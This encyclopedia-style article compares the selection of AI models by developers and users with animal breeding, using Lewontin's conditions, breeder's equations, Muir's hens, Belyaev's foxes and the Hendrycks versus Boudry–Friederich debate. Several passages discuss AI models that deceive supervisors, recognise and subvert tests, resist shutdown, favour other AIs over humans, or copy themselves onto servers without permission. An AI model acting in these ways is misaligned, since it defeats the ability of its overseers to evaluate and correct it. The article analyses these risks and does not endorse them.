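# Artificial selection of AI models by developers and users

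## What fitness means when people choose which models survive

Artificial selection of AI models is the process in which people's choices determine which models spread, which leave descendants and which disappear. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build models and eventually withdraw old ones from service. Users and businesses choose which models to use, and managers and investors decide how much computing power goes into the next round. The process resembles the breeding of dogs or wheat, and writers on AI describe it with terms from biology, especially "fitness".

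Fitness here is the rate at which a model, or a line of models, gains copies, use or descendants relative to its rivals. This definition is hard to apply mainly because a model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, it can gain users every month while nobody builds anything on it. Fitness also depends on many selectors, which choose by different criteria. A selector is any person, firm, government, computer program or other party whose choices change which models spread.

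### How a model multiplies

Most of these models are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. Their output depends on their weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. A large model has billions of weights. The developer starts with more or less random weights, runs an enormous quantity of text through the program, and uses an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust the weights little by little so that the program predicts the next token better. The weights usually stay fixed once the model is in service. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model but excludes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or business places before each conversation.

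A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. To serve users, a company loads the file onto many machines, adding machines when demand rises and freeing them when it falls. These running copies are identical, so adding more does not create a new model. Someone can make a new model by fine-tuning, which means training the finished weights further on other data. In distillation, a developer trains a different model, often a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing model, which passes on its behaviour but not its weights. Even a developer who starts again from random weights will normally reuse the designs, data and procedures that worked last time. A model and the models derived from it in any of these ways form a lineage.

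Retiring a model means no longer offering it, whether or not the developer keeps the weights. If only the developer has the weights, public use ends when the service closes. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall weights after their release. Other people can therefore keep running and modifying the model after the developer closes its own service.

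### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether a process counts as natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
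- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

The population evolves while all three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how little they require. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so the argument would work without genes. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

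Because the conditions are this general, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied them to software in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems vary because different customers need different systems. He calls heredity "retention", and requires only that each generation resemble the one before. A fine-tuned model plainly resembles the model it came from. He argues that a model trained from scratch also resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse successful architectures (the layout of the computation), datasets and training environments. Systems also differ in fitness, because people copy and imitate some more than others.

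Retention is a weaker requirement than Lewontin's, which was that the success of parents and offspring be correlated. Resemblance does not guarantee this correlation, since a developer can reuse nine tenths of a popular model's recipe and still produce a successor that customers dislike. Weights and recipes clearly pass from one AI model to the next, but only records of use and descent can show whether success does too.

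The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that markets often meet the three conditions. Products vary, new ones descend from old ones, and consumers' purchases let some lines flourish while others die out. But Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that the conditions don't specify where variants come from or who or what selects among them. Selection by a farmer who picks every ram by hand meets them as fully as selection by drought. Meeting the conditions therefore guarantees change but doesn't determine its direction, and Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether that change will be toward selfish systems.

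Variants arise differently in AI than in biology. Mutation is random, whereas designers build a change into a successor because they expect it to help, which is directed variation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) therefore distinguishes selection among existing models, which it calls Darwinian, from the passing on of learned improvements, which it calls Lamarckian. The second term comes from the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Both processes happen at once in AI, so a better successor is not by itself evidence of selection.

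Using biology's equations, as well as its terms, requires more assumptions than those on Lewontin's list. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) assumes, among other things, that a model's chance of becoming a parent rises in proportion to its performance, that the tasks stay roughly the same over the period, and that a model's success does not depend on which rivals are present. Dalla Riva considers these assumptions more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than for the commercial market. That seems right, because one competitor's launch can change what every other model is worth to its customers.

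### Methodical, unconscious and blind selection

In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin distinguished two kinds of selection by the breeder's intent. Methodical selection is done by eminent breeders who set out to make a new strain better than any in the country. Selection is unconscious when people only try to own and breed from the best animals. In Darwin's example, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those without meaning to change the breed, but over centuries this practice does change it. Both kinds are artificial selection because people's choices determine which animals reproduce.

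A developer practises methodical selection when it wants a model to refuse requests for help with weapons and discards every candidate that fails the test. Users who gradually move to the assistant whose manner they enjoy are practising unconscious selection. They don't intend to shape the next generation, but they do if the developer builds on whatever was popular.

Selection can produce results that nobody wants, as a small experiment shows. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of twenty AI agents working on arithmetic problems. Every agent ran on the same fixed weights, and only the system prompts differed. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a profitable agent's prompt replaced its own. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. Some of that rise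 may have come from the rewording itself, since accuracy also drifted up to 67% in a control group with random replacement, though that change was too uncertain to count as a trend. In a market that charged for each token of output and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but shorter working reduced the charge and also made answers less accurate. The researchers call the process blind competition because the agents never learned the payment rule. But people wrote the rule that determined which prompts survived, so the case is closer to that of a buyer who keeps the cheapest animals and ends up with a breed that nobody wanted.

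In fully blind selection, nobody chooses, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports a sandboxed case in which selection acted only on how well a language model copied itself. Outside such experiments, people still decide which models get copied. By the usual biological criterion, human control of reproduction, this makes AI models domesticated. Domestication in this sense doesn't imply any particular temperament, and Boudry and Friederich observe that a weapon system that a military selects for lethality would also be domesticated. A population that escapes human control and reproduces by itself is feral. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a similar distinction, between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, drawn by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels.

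### What the selectors select

When a user switches from one assistant to another, it is not obvious what they have rejected. Dalla Riva compares gradient descent to the growth of a single organism and holds that selection happens among finished models, so on that account the answer does not lie in training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same comparison but also lists gradient descent among the selection pressures, so usage is not settled.

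The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes the interactors, on which selection acts, from the things that evolve as a result, which the philosopher David Hull usually took to be lineages. A user deals with a running copy of a model, along with its price, system prompt and app. But selection cannot act among running copies of one model, because they do not differ, so a company that shuts down half of them at night is not selecting. The smallest thing that a user can prefer, or a developer can retire, is usually a set of weights, though in the arithmetic markets it was a prompt.

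A lineage can outlast every model in it, and so can a training recipe, which passes between firms as well as from one generation of models to the next. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) treats architectures as the things that evolve and human researchers as their environment. In this account, selection pressure comes from the researchers' intuitions, their choice of benchmarks (standard tests) and peer review. Firms also borrow one another's ideas, so a model's ancestry can run through several firms, which Boudry and Friederich count against any strict analogy with species. Companies themselves compete for money and staff, and a company can prosper while dropping a model or fail while its model is popular.

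What succeeds at one of these levels can be harmful at another. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply faster than normal ones inside the cell, but a cell that contains only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, a model sold below cost gains users quickly but loses money for the company that runs it.

### Three invented models

Suppose that three models finish a month with these results.

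| Model | Tokens served | Price per million tokens | Revenue | Derived models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 billion | $0.50 | $300,000 | 0 |
| B | 100 billion | $10 | $1,000,000 | 0 |
| C (open weights) | not recorded | free | $0 | 500 |

A leads on tokens served, which measures how much a model is used but not how valuable that use is. This measure also favors wordy models, which spend more tokens on the same job, and omits tokens people generate by running C on their own machines. B leads on revenue, which weights use by what customers will pay. Revenue misses free use and ignores costs, so if B costs $1.2 million a month to run, its owner loses $200,000 a month even though B has the highest revenue. C leads on descendants, the measure closest to a biologist's count of offspring, but this measure counts a hobbyist's abandoned experiment the same as a variant with a million users.

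Two further measures could reorder the three again. One is the computing power that people choose to give a model's successors, which is how Harris (2026) defines fitness in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Harris also shows that a single generation's allocation can mislead, because long-run success depends on how well the descendants produce successful descendants of their own. If B's owner spends all its profits on advertising while A's owner spends heavily on a successor to A, A may have more descendants in the long run.

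The other measure of fitness is how long a model stays in service. Persistence can matter even where nothing reproduces. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that long-lived clonal organisms adapt without the populations and reproduction that Lewontin's recipe requires. But a commercial model may stay in service for a long time only because customers find it troublesome to switch.

A benchmark score is a proxy for what a selector wants, not a measure of fitness, although Dalla Riva's table of correspondences equates fitness with performance across many benchmarks. A score may help explain why a model spreads, but a model can top every benchmark and never be released.

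Total usage is also a misleading measure of fitness, because fitness is a rate. If A goes from serving 600 billion tokens one month to 610 billion the next, and B goes from 100 billion to 150 billion, A has grown by less than 2% and B by 50%. A's share of their combined traffic fell from 86% to 80%. Measured by tokens served, B was fitter than A that month, even though A started with six times the volume.

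Changing the unit has the same effect. Suppose A's developer made A by distilling B. The two are rivals as sets of weights, but B's lineage now includes A, and that lineage served 700 billion tokens in the first month and earned $1.3 million. If the developer retires B, its weights are no longer in use, but the lineage keeps six sevenths of its traffic. We can't say which of the three is fittest until we choose both the unit and the measure.

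### Who controls which step

Fitness also depends on the environment. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copies strands of RNA. With an inhibitor present, an ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both took one minute, so the mutant had no advantage. An AI model's environment consists largely of selectors, and each kind acts at a different step.

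Developers decide which experimental versions to release, which finished model to train further, and, for closed models, when to retire them. When they release a model's weights, they give up control over how others fine-tune it, and anyone with enough hardware can produce a descendant.

Users determine how many copies of a model run by choosing among the models on offer. They can do this without judging quality themselves. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models a population of 512 users in which the less successful tend to imitate the choices of the more successful, so a model spreads when others can see that its users do well. Business customers make fewer choices, but each has a larger effect because a firm that builds a model into its product chooses for everyone who uses the product. Most of those people may never learn which model they are using.

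Investors influence selection indirectly, by funding companies. Their money limits how much computing power a developer can use to build successors, and it can sustain a line of models through years when they earn less than they cost. Governments can ban a model or favour one by buying it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists regulators, developers and consumers among those whose choices influence which models are used, banned or copied.

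AI systems now select models too. Programs grade candidate answers during training, score finished models against each other, and route a customer's request to whichever model looks cheapest or best for the task. An AI agent may also choose which other systems to deal with, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such agents may come to favour other AIs over humans because of speed, cost, compatibility or bias. A person usually installed the grader or router and set its criteria, so the selection is still methodical, though indirect. If the program favours something outside those criteria and nobody notices, its owner is selecting for that as well.

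## What animal and plant breeding shows about a selector's intentions

Animal and plant breeders have always selected for things they hadn't noticed. They now have equations that predict how far a trait will shift when they choose parents by some measure, and how far other traits will shift with it. The breeders' aim is not in these equations and affects the result only through what they measure and where they measure it, so competent breeders have sometimes got the opposite of what they wanted.

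### The breeder's equation

The basic result is

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of their population. The response, R, is the difference between the offspring's average and that same population average. The heritability, h², ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation among individuals that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. If a flock averages 100 on some scale and the breeder picks parents that average 110, then with a heritability of 0.3 the offspring should average 103. The parents' other seven units came from good feed, luck or combinations of genes that break up in mating, so the offspring do not inherit them.

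Breeders often rewrite the equation to separate the things they control. They divide S by the trait's standard deviation to get the intensity of selection, i. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) gives the response as intensity times accuracy times genetic spread. Accuracy is the correlation between what the breeder measures and the inherited value the breeder wants to raise. If the breeder measures the animal's own trait, and no animal affects another, accuracy is h, the square root of heritability, and the formula reduces to h²S.

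The breeder decides which inherited value to aim for, but the accuracy of selection depends on how well the measurement correlates with that value. If accuracy is zero, selection does not improve the trait. Accuracy can also be negative, in which case selection makes the trait worse, and choosing parents more strictly makes it worsen faster.

### Side effects of a single criterion

Even an accurate measure can have unwanted effects, because many genes influence more than one trait. Breeders calculate the change in a trait they did not select, called the correlated response, as

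CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_g · σ_y

Here x is the trait the breeder selects for and y is a trait the breeder ignores. The h's are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities, and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. The genetic correlation, r_g, runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when genes that raise x tend to lower y.

When i = 1, the parents average one standard deviation above the population in x. If both h's are 0.5, the genetic correlation is −0.4 and σ_y is 10, then CR = 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 10 = −1, so y falls by one unit per generation although nobody selected for that change. If x also has a standard deviation of 10, it gains 2.5 units in the same generation, and a breeder who records only x sees the gain but not the loss. Over ten generations, y would fall by ten units if the figures stayed constant, but they often change because selection itself alters the genetic correlations,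 as Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) point out in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.

Breeders have selected broiler chickens for fast growth and meat yield, and the birds now reproduce poorly unless farmers manage their feed intensively, according to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025). Such a side effect can go unnoticed because the birds still breed as long as the farmer controls their feed. Plant breeders who wanted lupins that livestock would eat more readily produced plants with less protection against insects.

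### Muir's hens

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt, begun in 1982, to breed this behaviour out of White Leghorns. Muir housed each cock's daughters together in a shared cage, then kept or rejected the whole family based on how the cage had done. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the average hen survived 348 days of the year instead of 169. Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation.

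Muir and colleagues also describe a later comparison with two other lines from the same commercial stock. One was an unselected control, and the other was a new sample of the company's birds, taken after the company had spent about 20 more years breeding them for output in single-bird cages.

| Line | What the breeder measured | Egg output when caged alone | Deaths by 58 weeks in 12-bird cages |
|---|---|---|---|
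| Company line | Output of hens caged alone | Highest | 89% |
| Muir's line | Performance of whole family cages | Middle | 20% |
| Control | Nothing | Lowest | 54% |

The company's birds were the best layers in the solitary cages where the company tested them. In shared cages, they laid fewer eggs than Muir's line and nearly all died. Nobody at the company wanted hens that kill each other, but egg counts from solitary cages can't show how a hen treats her neighbours.

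The company line was bred outside the experiment, so 20 years of commercial breeding could have changed it in other ways too. The researchers also left the beaks untrimmed and the lights bright to let the pecking show in full. Farms trim beaks and dim the lights, so the 89% is not what farmers saw. The fairer comparison is between Muir's line, at 20%, and the control, at 54%.

Ellen and colleagues set out the theory behind this result. Each animal has a direct effect on its own trait and a social effect on the same trait in each of its cage-mates. In a cage of n animals, an animal's total contribution is its direct effect plus (n − 1) times its social effect. For example, a hen in a cage of five might have genes that add 10 days to her own life and take 3 days from each of the other four. Her total contribution is 10 − (4 × 3) = −2 days. A breeder who records individual survival will pick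 her as a mother, and the next generation will die sooner.

Selecting the longest-lived hens can raise or lower survival, depending on the population. Ellen and colleagues used measured genetic values to predict how one generation of selection at an intensity of 1 would change survival. Choosing the longest-lived individuals from cages of unrelated hens would add 9.7 days in purebred hens, whose long-lived birds tended to help their neighbours survive. It would subtract 8.1 days in crossbred hens, because long-lived birds tended to harm their neighbours. Choosing whole cages instead would add 10.5 days in the crossbreds.

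Muir and colleagues describe a quail experiment that avoids the weakness of the hen comparison. Researchers selected two lines for body weight in the same way, but housed one line in cages of half-siblings and the other in cages of strangers. Weight rose about ten times as fast among the half-siblings, and hardly at all among the strangers. Deaths from fighting and cannibalism were 6.6% among the half-siblings and 8.5% among the strangers. A bird that attacks its siblings lowers the weights of birds that share many of its genes, which makes its family look worse to the breeder. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an earlier trial in which selecting quail on direct effects alone produced no gain in weight and a rise in deaths. The breeders wanted heavier quail in every line, but got them only where selection took account of harm to cage-mates.

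### The farm foxes

The Russian farm-fox experiment is the best-known attempt to breed for a single behaviour and see what else changes. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started it in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. His team put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the animals that reacted with the least fear. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021), only about 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation.

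Belyaev selected foxes for tameness, and within about ten generations he had foxes that craved human attention, as he intended. The experiment is famous for changes he did not select for, including piebald coats, floppy ears, turned-up tails and a longer breeding season. Many biologists took these changes as proof that selection for tameness alone produces the look of a domestic animal.

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced Belyaev's foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept them since the 1880s. The breeders deliberately selected for white markings. Their foxes were unusually friendly, and a few had floppy ears even as adults. A Canadian promoter shipped 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Belyaev was therefore selecting among differences his foxes already carried, which helps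 explain why they changed so quickly. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

The traits were also rarer than the experiment's fame suggests. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. Ears that were slow to stand up, the source of the floppy-eared image, appeared in 0.23% and 0.17%. Some selected foxes mated outside the normal season, but no pups from those matings survived. Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain even large differences between two such small breeding populations. The skull study reports that the team periodically brought in foxes from other farms to guard against this, which reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. Belyaev's staff also knew which traits he hoped to see, and this may have influenced their judgement of which foxes were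 tame.

### The dispute over a domestication syndrome

The foxes are part of a wider debate about whether domestic animals share a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that usually includes tameness, patchy coats, smaller brains and shorter faces. Lord and colleagues define the syndrome as traits that become more common as a direct genetic consequence of selection for tameness. To count, a trait must appear or spread when that selection starts, be more common in the selected population, and occur together with tameness in individual animals. Neither the foxes nor any of the seven other mammals they checked met all of these conditions for any trait. Often this was because nobody had collected the data, so the finding is mostly a lack of evidence for the syndrome.

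Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that these criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that the comparisons behind those features are often invalid. For example, researchers had compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. Lord and colleagues accept that domestic animals share tameness, but say this is only because people call an animal domestic partly for being tame.

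Other researchers still consider the experiment good evidence. *The domestication of the larynx* (2024) cites a successful repeat with wild-caught rats, in which selection for tameness again changed traits that nobody had selected for. Lord and colleagues mention that Belyaev's rats came from a population that already lived close to people, so the repeat may have the same weakness as the original.

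In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) accept that domestic animals changed in loosely similar ways but reject the popular explanation that selection for tameness disturbs the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that contribute to many tissues. They argue that captivity changed breeding conditions in similar ways for many species. Males no longer had to fight for mates or attract them, and females had different food, fewer predators and more stress. In their view, these similar pressures produced similar changes without any shared genetic mechanism.

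The argument resumed in 2025, when Lord and colleagues objected that using the syndrome to decide which populations are domestic is circular, because a biologist must already know which populations are domestic to test for the syndrome. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, replied that archaeologists avoid this circularity by comparing domestic plants and animals with remains of their ancestors. They added that fear of humans is an inherited trait, and that Lord's group therefore relies on part of the syndrome too. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (2025), an earlier paper by Spengler and other colleagues, defends "syndrome" as a loose name for parallel trends, as biologists use it in "island syndrome".

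Much of this dispute is about terminology. The evidence reasonably supports the parallel trends as a description, but there is much less support for the causal claim that selecting for tameness brings the other traits with it. An analogy with AI would need that causal claim. The proposed mechanisms involve embryos, hormones and competition for mates, which have no counterpart in software. So the foxes are no reason to expect that a model selected for agreeableness will acquire a fixed set of other traits. Such selection could still have side effects of a different kind, and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, may be one.

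### Control of reproduction, and its loss

The usual test for domestication is human control of reproduction, which fits broiler chickens well but village dogs badly. Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that 76% to 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. They propose calling a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a human-made environment, regardless of who chooses the mates. *What is domestication?* (Purugganan, 2022) defines domestication as a partnership in which one species controls the fitness of another in return for resources or services. This definition requires control but not intention, so it counts some insects as domesticators too.

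A trait that suits people is weak evidence that anyone selected for it, because many species became domestic without anybody planning it. Chickens descend from red junglefowl that came to feed where people grew dry rice, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. An analysis that Lord and colleagues cite attributes large grains to competition among seedlings in cultivated ground, rather than to farmers saving the best seed. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter snouts in urban raccoons than in rural ones and interprets this as a possible early sign of domestication, though snouts measured from photographs are slight evidence.

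Domestic populations can also escape. The dingoes of Australia descend from domestic dogs and evolved to live without people. Cats depend on human settlements across most of their range, but in Australia, where they have few competitors, they survive on their own even in remote desert. Free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States. In each case the outcome depended on the surroundings as well as the animal, and Spengler and Oliveira use this to object to Lord's definition. As a child, Spengler often saw cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, but few live there now that coyotes have returned. They argue that, under Lord's definition, successful conservation would make cats more domestic even if the cats themselves didn't change.

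The two definitions would classify an escaped AI model differently. A model that copied itself onto rented servers without anyone's permission would be feral by the test of reproductive control. But it would still need chips, electricity and networks that people maintain, so by Lord's test it would remain dependent on people. Unlike the first dingoes, which descended from wolves, it would also have no ancestors that had lived without people. The history of feral animals is therefore a poor guide to how such a model would fare.

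### Which results carry over to AI models

A poultry breeder can estimate heritability because large numbers of related hens live in similar cages. AI developers have far fewer lineages to compare, and they change many things at once between a model and its successor while their rivals change too. Nobody can reliably estimate the heritability of market success, so the breeder's equation cannot predict how well the next model will do. Its logic does apply when a developer trains several candidate versions, tests them all and keeps the top scorer, whose lead is partly luck. The reliability of the test then takes the place of heritability. If real differences account for 30% of the variance in scores, a candidate that scores 10 points above the average should score only about 3 points above it on a fresh test of the same kind.

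Shorter generations speed up every response to selection, including the unwanted ones. Foxes breed once a year, so a trait that declines by one unit per generation declines by one unit a year. If a team selected a new fine-tuned version of a model every week and the correlation held, the decline would be about 50 units a year. Short generations also leave less time to observe each one. Ellen and colleagues had this problem when they selected hens for survival inside a commercial breeding company. Survival data arrive late in a hen's life, and to keep to the company's schedule they had to choose parents before most of the data were in. Selection was therefore weak, and the results were erratic: the selected hens outlived the controls by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth. A developer who starts training a successor before the present model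 has been in use for long faces the same trade-off between speed and information.

The comparison with breeding is weakest where developers can introduce the variation they want. Belyaev could only choose among foxes that already differed, but AI developers can build in an ability that no earlier model had, so the breeder's equation does not limit how far a successor may surpass its best ancestor. Developers can also train the next version against a side effect. Poultry breeders do something similar when they select on two traits at once, but the two-trait quail programme gained less than theory predicted, probably because of errors in the researchers' estimates of the genetic correlations. Developers have no such estimates for most pairs of traits. They can correct a side effect only after somebody has measured it, so the main lesson of the correlated response still applies to them, which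 is that selectors should record the traits they are not selecting for.

Traits also move between AI lineages more freely than between animal breeds. Breeders do cross distant stock, and Lord and colleagues note that most commercial pigs today have more than 30% East Asian ancestry. But a pig breeder has to import pigs, whereas an AI firm can copy another firm's training recipe without obtaining the model. When a breeder culls a line, any genes found only in that line disappear. Retiring a model removes much less, because other firms may already be using its methods. This copying also makes it harder to tell why a trait is common, since the trait may have spread by imitation from a model that failed.

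Breeders and AI developers both judge mainly by what they can observe. Darwin wrote that man can act only on "external and visible characters". Breeders can now also read DNA markers, and developers can inspect a model's internal computations, but neither can yet predict from these how the animal or model will behave in every situation. A fox cannot work out that the hand in its cage is a test, whereas a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly. Boudry and Friederich accept that an AI which was already selfish and understood how people were selecting it could be expected to subvert the process. The hen and fox experiments provide no evidence about that possibility, so good results on a behavioural test are weaker evidence about such a model than about a fox.

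Muir's result carries over to AI best because it depends not on genes but only on a score that leaves out what the winner does to others. A developer who tests coding agents one at a time may pick one that finishes quickly by leaving errors for other agents to fix, just as the company picked hens that laid well alone. Ellen and colleagues show that when all members of a group are clones, the response always goes in the direction of selection, because any harm an animal does falls on its own genotype. Running a team of identical copies and scoring the whole team should therefore expose a model that hinders its own copies. The test would miss harm to people or to other firms' models, because they are not part of the team.

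Ellen and colleagues point out that selection cannot raise the average rate at which animals win fights, because every fight has one winner and one loser. The same is true of rankings in which users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The average win rate stays at one half however good or bad the models become, so a developer who selects for wins over many generations cannot tell from this average whether the answers have improved.

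## The argument over whether AI models are bred or naturally selected

Writers on AI have disputed since 2023 whether people control which AI models succeed as much as poultry breeders control which hens reproduce. Hendrycks argues that competition leaves people little real choice about which models succeed, and that the winners will tend to be selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI models are domesticated, and that domesticated lines take on the traits their breeders favour. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think AI could soon evolve outside human control, but do not claim that it already does.

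### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks expects competition to dominate AI development, because companies and armies that hold back will lose to those that don't. He also believes that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. By this definition, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish, and so is a program that takes over a person's job. The definition is so broad that his conclusion is easy to reach but not very alarming. Losing control of AI would involve narrower traits, such as deceiving supervisors, gathering power and resisting shutdown. Hendrycks notes in an appendix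 that power-seeking and self-preservation can also lower fitness, so the claim that selection favours these narrower traits needs a separate argument.

Hendrycks's main argument concerns rules. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second agent should do better whenever undetected lawbreaking is profitable. A firm could select the second agent without intending to break the law, just by keeping whichever agent gets better results. Hendrycks thinks a few careful developers could not prevent this, because other people's less altruistic models would outcompete theirs. But the argument works only where the gains from breaking rules exceed the losses from getting caught, which varies between industries. A bank that could lose its licence, for example, has good reason to pay more for the agent that obeys the law.

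Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the mathematical basis for applying Darwin's theory outside biology, and it helps to locate the weak point in his argument:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a model has, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz is the difference in z between a model and the average of its descendants. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive when models with more of the trait leave more descendants. The other term is the change between parent and descendant, which in AI includes designers' deliberate changes.

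Suppose half the models in a population mislead their users about finished work. If users notice, and honest models leave three descendants each while misleading ones leave one, the misleading share falls from 50% to 25% in a generation. If users don't notice and the numbers are reversed, it rises to 75%. Retraining that corrected a third of the misleading descendants would only bring the share back to 50%. The equation and Lewontin's conditions hold in all these cases, so satisfying them doesn't show whether selection favours deception. Hendrycks has to show that the covariance is positive for the traits he fears.

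In the same appendix, he explains why he doesn't separate natural from artificial selection. The people nominally in charge of AI choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want, so he concludes that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He cites the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who considers the distinction unimportant to biological theory. He also doubts that artificial selection would work if people tried it, because training can't remove every form of deception and people may already depend on a system by the time they discover a bad trait. It may then be too late to replace the system, just as it is now too late to shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

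Hendrycks is right that selectors are often constrained, as in his example of the web browser. Microsoft once used its monopoly to push Internet Explorer on people, but users left because they preferred a faster and more secure browser, and the company now develops one built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Competition forced Microsoft to follow its customers, and whether that makes products more selfish depends on what customers reward.

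### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which also covers breeding, to show that AI undergoes natural selection. He then predicts that AI will be selfish based on the record of wild animals, which evolved by blind selection. The difference matters because breeding favors the traits breeders want. Breeders made many dog breeds meek by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from mating, while other breeders produced dogs that would fight.

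Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models, like dogs, are shaped by artificial selection. People decided to build, approve and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect people to weed out systems that look selfish or deceitful, so these traits should reduce a model's fitness, other things being equal.

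They overstate their case when they write that, in domesticated evolution, everything depends on the desires of the breeders. Breeders trying to produce more productive hens ended up with hens that killed their cage-mates, because they measured the wrong thing. This doesn't show that Hendrycks is right, since a faulty measure need not favour selfishness, but it does mean we can't predict that models will be good just because their developers have good intentions.

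Boudry and Friederich compare AI with evolution in the wild using Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces". Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places each population along several dimensions. Paradigm cases have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and a fairly smooth "fitness landscape", meaning a small change in an organism usually makes a small change in its success. Selection can then improve a population step by step. Marginal cases lack some of these features. For example, empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

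| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian population | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random errors and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including new designs |
| Ancestry | A few parents in the previous generation | Ideas from many models and firms |
| Reason for success | Mostly the organism's own traits | The model's traits, but also its price, marketing and default settings |
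| Selector | None | Developers, customers, investors and regulators |

AI is far from the paradigm on every row, and Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Designers can speed up progress by aiming their changes well, but the selector determines its direction. Boudry and Friederich also argue that borrowing between firms weakens natural selection. It does weaken selection among separate lines of models, but it weakens selection among training methods less, because a method that makes models more popular can spread to rival firms whatever its side effects.

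If companies let programs decide which models to copy and modify, the process moves closer to blind selection, even though people set the programs up. Boudry and Friederich accept that a truly Darwinian contest among AI systems, over many generations, would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They can't rule out that someone will stage such a contest deliberately or that systems will escape by accident.

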